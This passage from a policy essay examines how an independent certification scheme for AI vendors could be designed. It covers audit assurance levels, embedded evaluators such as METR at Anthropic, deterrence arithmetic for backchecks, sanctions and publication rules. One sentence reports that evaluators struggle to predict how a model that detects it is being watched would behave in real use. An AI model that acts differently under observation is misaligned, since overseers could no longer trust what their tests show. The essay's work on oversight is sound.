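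The scheme has to set the 80% before anyone sees a result, or the parties will be tempted to settle on whatever the vendor achieved. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend fixing questions, measures and pass marks in advance. They propose outside audits for the companies that build the most capable models, in which auditors verify the companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards.

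A company's claim can be too vague to verify. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticises OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI, which refers to a superhuman research scientist but names no benchmark or method. OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. According to the paper, outsiders tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

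A precise claim leaves out other risks, so software that meets all three of the hospital's conditions could still leak patient records. Vendors will also prepare for a test they know, so the scheme can keep the claim fixed and change the inserted errors every year.

### The scope and who draws it

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists integration failures among the main causes. A change to how the control software worked with the rest of the aircraft was released without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors.

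The hospital's software could fail in a similar way. The model might rank patients correctly in the laboratory, but the hospital's record system might send it blood pressure readings 20 minutes late. Or the screen might show clinicians only the ten patients ranked most urgent, so they never see anyone the model has ranked too low. A certificate for the model alone would be accurate but wouldn't protect these patients.

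Davis and colleagues reviewed audits that look for such faults between a system's components, between the system and its surroundings, or between separate systems. They screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 that treated integration as central. Of those, 65.5% proposed or outlined a method instead of applying an existing one, and 29.3% dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI. The database searches date from November 2024, so the review misses newer work, but a designer should still expect to pilot an integration audit before relying on it. Aviation's principle of testing at the level where the fault would occur transfers easily. For example, to find out whether late readings cause wrong rankings, someone has to test the software in a hospital.

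The scheme should therefore set the audit's scope and include whatever can change the certified decision: the model, the screen, the data feeds and everyone who can release an update. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it.

A wide scope is hardest on small vendors that build on a larger company's model. They may be unable to show an auditor how the model was trained, and as Davis and colleagues point out, they can be held responsible for failures in technology they hardly control. The scheme could audit the shared model once and charge each small vendor only for testing its own integration. Letting small vendors certify themselves would be cheaper still, but South Africa's experience with affidavits shows that some companies would abuse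 this option.

### Evidence and access

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a method that a small scheme could afford to try. They set five requirements for assessing an AI system. The assessment should examine both results and the process behind them, cover every stage and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, recommend specific improvements, and have evidence that it works. Their prototype has four parts:

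- a matrix that records who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for each of these people, including users and those whom the system affects
- a rubric that compares the process and the results with best practice
- a template for the report, based on practice in business accounting

At the hospital's vendor, the matrix might list the physician as the approver of releases. The assessor would then ask the physician and the engineers separately how the last release happened, and check whether their accounts match the matrix.

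Kim and colleagues applied the prototype to a document-tagging tool at a large private company and to a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. This support is limited because it comes from six interviews and only two pilots, both run by the method's designers, and they call for larger and longer studies.

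The prototype is also meant to help organisations improve, but a certifier has to expect some applicants to mislead her. A vendor can coach its staff before interviews, so she should check their answers against release logs. An assessor who has recommended an improvement shouldn't certify it later, because she would be judging her own advice.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the largest AI companies. A level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

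| Level and duration | Access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, incident and decision records, staff from several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
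| AAL-3, several years | All models, detailed logs, safety-related messages, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Collusion, tampered monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, short-notice visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

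The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, the two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, and its cost estimates are very uncertain.

AAL-1 would be a poor basis for a certificate of human control, because the auditor relies largely on the company's own account of how it is run. At AAL-2, the auditor reads release checklists and records of disputes, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. That could well expose the hospital vendor's part-time physician, whose records are genuine, but it might not expose a company that had fabricated its records.

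Companies will reasonably object that this access endangers trade secrets, especially if one auditor works for several competitors. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or devices and letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material. A secure computing environment can also hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the company. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems not in commercial use. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

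### Who assigns and pays the auditor

The Gujarat experiment supports assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee, at least when someone also checks their work. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) suggests something similar for the most powerful models. To prevent "evaluator shopping", government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones at random. Governments or a common industry fund could pay them.

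At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. At lower levels, they would at least limit how much an auditor depends financially on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but frontier AI has so few companies that a specialist auditor might have trouble staying below it.

They also foresee fronting among auditors. A firm with no conflicts of interest could sign as lead auditor while a conflicted subcontractor did all the work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which improved results in financial auditing. A signature alone wouldn't have stopped Swifambo, so the scheme should also ask the lead auditor to explain the evidence without the subcontractor present.

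Qualified auditors are scarce, which limits how many vendors a scheme can cover. Suppose 60 vendors need a yearly audit and each audit takes a team three months. A team can do four a year, so the scheme needs 15 teams. If it also backchecks half the vendors, and each backcheck takes as much work as an audit, it needs 23. With only ten teams, it could audit 26 vendors a year and backcheck half of them. It would do better to start with the 26 whose products could do the most harm than to rush through all 60. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers for technical parts of the work, which could help the scheme grow.

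### Embedded evaluators and the charge of regulatory capture

Some proposals would place outsiders inside the companies full-time. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, but that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

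Anthropic's chief executive wants to make such access compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation for frontier AI companies with five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
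- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, or a model's training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators get "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period, restricts the use of much stronger models to build the next ones.
- Legislation moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

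The first three concern assessment, and the last two the pace of development. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests under the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Critics doubt that an evaluator can restrain the company that invited it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about revocation is persuasive as long as companies grant access voluntarily. A law could require access, but it wouldn't produce more evaluators or weaken their social ties to the companies.

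David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but start-ups can't. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, and 10% at one that earns $10 million.

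A size threshold can exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those people can download and modify. A threshold that protects start-ups leaves those models unexamined, so the scheme's designers have to decide whether that is worse in their market than burdening start-ups.

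A large company can also benefit from influencing the details of a scheme. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for explaining how federal law would override state law far more fully than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or organise the assessors. A company that later fills in those gaps could choose tests it already passes. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both the AI and auditing industries significant representation on the board that oversees auditors, which is a sensible safeguard for a small scheme too.

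None of these American proposals was law by early December 2026.

### Backchecks and the arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose that real compliance costs a vendor $6 million and nominal compliance costs $1 million. The certificate is worth $15 million, and the fine for faking is $5 million. Faking saves $5 million but risks losing $20 million, the value of the certificate plus the fine. Faking pays better when r − f > p(B + F), so honesty pays better only if the chance of detection exceeds 5/20, or 25%.

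Now suppose that ordinary audits never expose a front, and that the scheme backchecks 20% of vendors. If a backcheck catches half of the fronts it examines, the chance of detection is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. A front's expected loss is then $2 million, less than the $5 million it saves.

| Remedy | What deterrence requires | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More backchecks | Over 50% of vendors, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | At $1 million each, they cost over $500,000 per vendor on average instead of $200,000 |
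| A larger fine | Over $35 million, since 10% of $50 million is $5 million | Some vendors couldn't pay it |
| Better backchecks | Not enough alone, since even perfect ones on 20% of vendors give only 20% | Longer tests and more skilled staff |
| Both more and better | For example, 30% of vendors and a 90% catch rate, which gives 27% | A 90% catch rate may be out of reach |

If the scheme funds backchecks with a levy on all vendors, the levy doesn't change a vendor's incentive to fake compliance, because honest and dishonest vendors both pay it.

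The catch rate is the least certain number here, because nobody knows how many fronts the backchecks missed. The scheme can estimate it by planting fronts of its own, as American investigators did when they invented firms to test the HUBZone program. If backchecks catch 10 of 20 planted fronts, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 30% to 70%. At 30%, the scheme would have to backcheck more than 80% of vendors to catch 25% of all fronts, so it needs either a wide safety margin or many more planted fronts.

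A backcheck should repeat the tests that matter, such as the inserted errors and the drill in which the physician rejects a release. It adds less if the software can recognise the tests both times. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators already struggle to predict how a model that detects it is being watched would behave in real use. Backcheckers should therefore also compare test results with logs from ordinary days.

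### Control as a condition of passing

On South Africa's generic scorecard, points elsewhere can make up for a complete lack of control. Giving control more weight might not fix this. If control carries 30 of 100 points and the pass mark is 75, a vendor with all 70 points elsewhere needs only 5 of the 30 control points, which it might earn with an impressive job title.

Any scorecard that adds up points lets a vendor make up for failing one requirement by scoring well on others. That may be acceptable for two kinds of staff training, which can substitute for each other, but the other items all depend on control. A thorough risk assessment does little good if the head of engineering can ignore it, and an incident plan is of little use if nobody has the power to stop the software. The scheme should therefore require a vendor to meet the control requirement first, and only then count points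 for everything else.

This makes mistakes more serious. Suppose the scheme separately tests the five decisions that amount to control, from changing the model to dismissing its overseers. If each test wrongly fails an honest vendor 5% of the time, independently of the others, the vendor has only about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing all five.

The scheme could require a second examiner to reach the same conclusion on the same test before failing a vendor. If the examiners' errors are independent, each test then wrongly fails 0.25% of honest vendors, and all five together fail about 1.2%. But this also helps fronts. If each examiner has an independent 50% chance of spotting a front's one weak point, both will spot it only 25% of the time. The second examiner should therefore see more evidence than the first, such as private interviews with people who have left the vendor.

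The scheme also needs a separate minimum for accuracy, because overseers with full authority can still miss most errors.

### The benefit and its timing

A front that has collected half of the $15 million and can keep it risks only $7.5 million plus the fine. The chance of detection then has to exceed 5/12.5, or 40%, instead of 25%.

A buyer can reduce this problem by starting with a small contract and releasing the rest after a backcheck or a year of satisfactory records. The contract can also give the buyer a right to repayment, though that is worth little if the vendor has spent the money. The delay also hurts honest vendors, especially small ones that need the income to pay for real compliance. To help them, the buyer could pay promptly for finished work and hold back only the right to bid for larger contracts.

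Making the certificate less valuable makes it easier to deter some vendors from fronting and harder to deter others. Suppose its value falls from $15 million to $7 million. A vendor whose real compliance would cost $20 million is now deterred from applying with a front once the detection rate reaches 50%, rather than 70%. But the ordinary vendor has less to lose if caught, so deterring it now requires a detection rate above 5/12, or about 42%. A designer who expects both kinds of vendor should change the timing of the benefit before reducing its value.

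### Sanctions and a general clause

The scheme also needs a general anti-avoidance clause, because a rule against false statements and a list of known tricks would still miss some fronts. The clause could read: "The scheme may refuse or withdraw a certificate if an arrangement meets a criterion on paper but does not give the named person the power that the criterion describes."

Vendors will reasonably complain that they can't predict how an official will read the general clause. Unlike South Africa's B-BBEE Commission, an AI scheme could offer binding rulings in advance. A vendor would describe its whole arrangement and could rely on the ruling as long as the description was complete and nothing changed. The scheme would publish each ruling without the vendor's name. It would need a small expert staff to issue rulings, and some vendors would use them to find out exactly how little they had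 to do. Breaches of the general clause should also lead only to civil remedies, such as withdrawal or repayment.

Anthropic's framework is more cautious about discretion. In one of its options, a government agency could block further models only after specific violations, not on its own assessment of risk, and might have to go to court first. Two of the listed violations would cover audits that exist only on paper: an evaluator who is not sufficiently independent or qualified, and one who had too little time or access. Companies can predict how such a list will be applied more easily than a general clause, and a list is probably better suited to a power as drastic as banning a product. But a company that avoided every listed violation could still deprive its safety staff of real authority. The framework would also scale fines with a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated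 violations.

Because backchecks can wrongly fail honest vendors, a scheme that wants to keep small vendors should prefer more frequent backchecks to larger fines. Suppose backchecks catch half of the fronts but also wrongly fail 4% of the honest vendors they examine, who then lose as much as a front would. To deter faking, the scheme must either backcheck just over 54% of vendors at the original fine, or keep backchecks at 20% and raise the fine to over $39 million. An honest vendor's expected loss is about $435,000 either way. But with more backchecks, about one honest vendor in 46 loses $20 million, while with the larger fine, one in 125 loses over $54 million, which few small vendors could survive.

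A quick appeal to people who had no part in the original decision would reduce the harm further. The vendor should normally keep its certificate during the appeal, unless patients or others are in immediate danger.

Large fines also fail against a company with few assets. A vendor that owns $2 million can pay at most $2 million of a $35 million fine. The scheme can demand a deposit or an insurer's guarantee, and can bar the people behind the vendor from applying through another company. A deposit would burden honest start-ups, so the scheme might require it only from new vendors that seek large contracts.

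### What reopens a certificate

A certificate with a three-year term can outlive the product it describes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers use the system. When one of them changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed the change. For human control, the list should also include people and contracts:

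- a new majority owner, or an investor with a new veto
- the departure of the overseer, or a change in who can dismiss her
- a management contract that moves decisions to another company
- a new supplier for the underlying model

A vendor may have to switch models without warning. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts. A vendor in that position may have only days to switch, and its old certificate would provide little information about the replacement.

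Reviewing every change in full would be unaffordable. The hospital's vendor made 24 releases in two years, which would cost $12 million a year at $1 million per audit. Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often something is checked to how fast it changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they occur, and leave everyday behaviour to automated monitoring. They admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change should require recertification.

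The scheme also has to settle who decides which changes are minor. If the vendor decides, it has a reason to call every change minor, so the scheme should examine a random sample of the changes labelled that way. Suppose two of ten supposedly minor updates were major. The probability that a sample of three would include at least one of them is 1 − (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8), or about 53%. If the sample contains a mislabelled update, the scheme should examine all ten.

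### What to publish

The hospital can't tell from a badge which version passed or what the auditor wasn't allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose that the audit report describe its scope and exclusions, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board, and in some cases its regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

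Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how much such a summary can disclose. Сизов quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto METR's reports, that it can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether a redaction is justified. Anthropic had broader redaction rights over an assessment published in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The two sets of terms may come from separate agreements.

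METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, though they can't check the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but disagreed with Anthropic by finding it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing this disagreement is modest evidence of independence, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic could have left it out.

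A certification scheme can let its own staff read the full report and rule on disputed redactions. It should also register each audit before it begins and later publish the result, or the fact that the vendor withdrew. Otherwise vendors can pay for an audit and withhold a bad result, as some New York employers reportedly did. If a vendor fixes a problem during the audit, the report should include both the original finding and the repair, because a buyer may want to know that a safeguard such as a physician's veto is only a month old.

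Publishing failures can ruin an honest vendor that failed by mistake, so the scheme should wait to publish them until any appeal is over. It should keep the inserted errors secret while it plans to reuse them. Staff can also compare a few certificate holders' advertisements with their certificates each month. If a vendor is selling version 3 with a certificate for version 2, the scheme should make it correct the advertisement and tell its customers.
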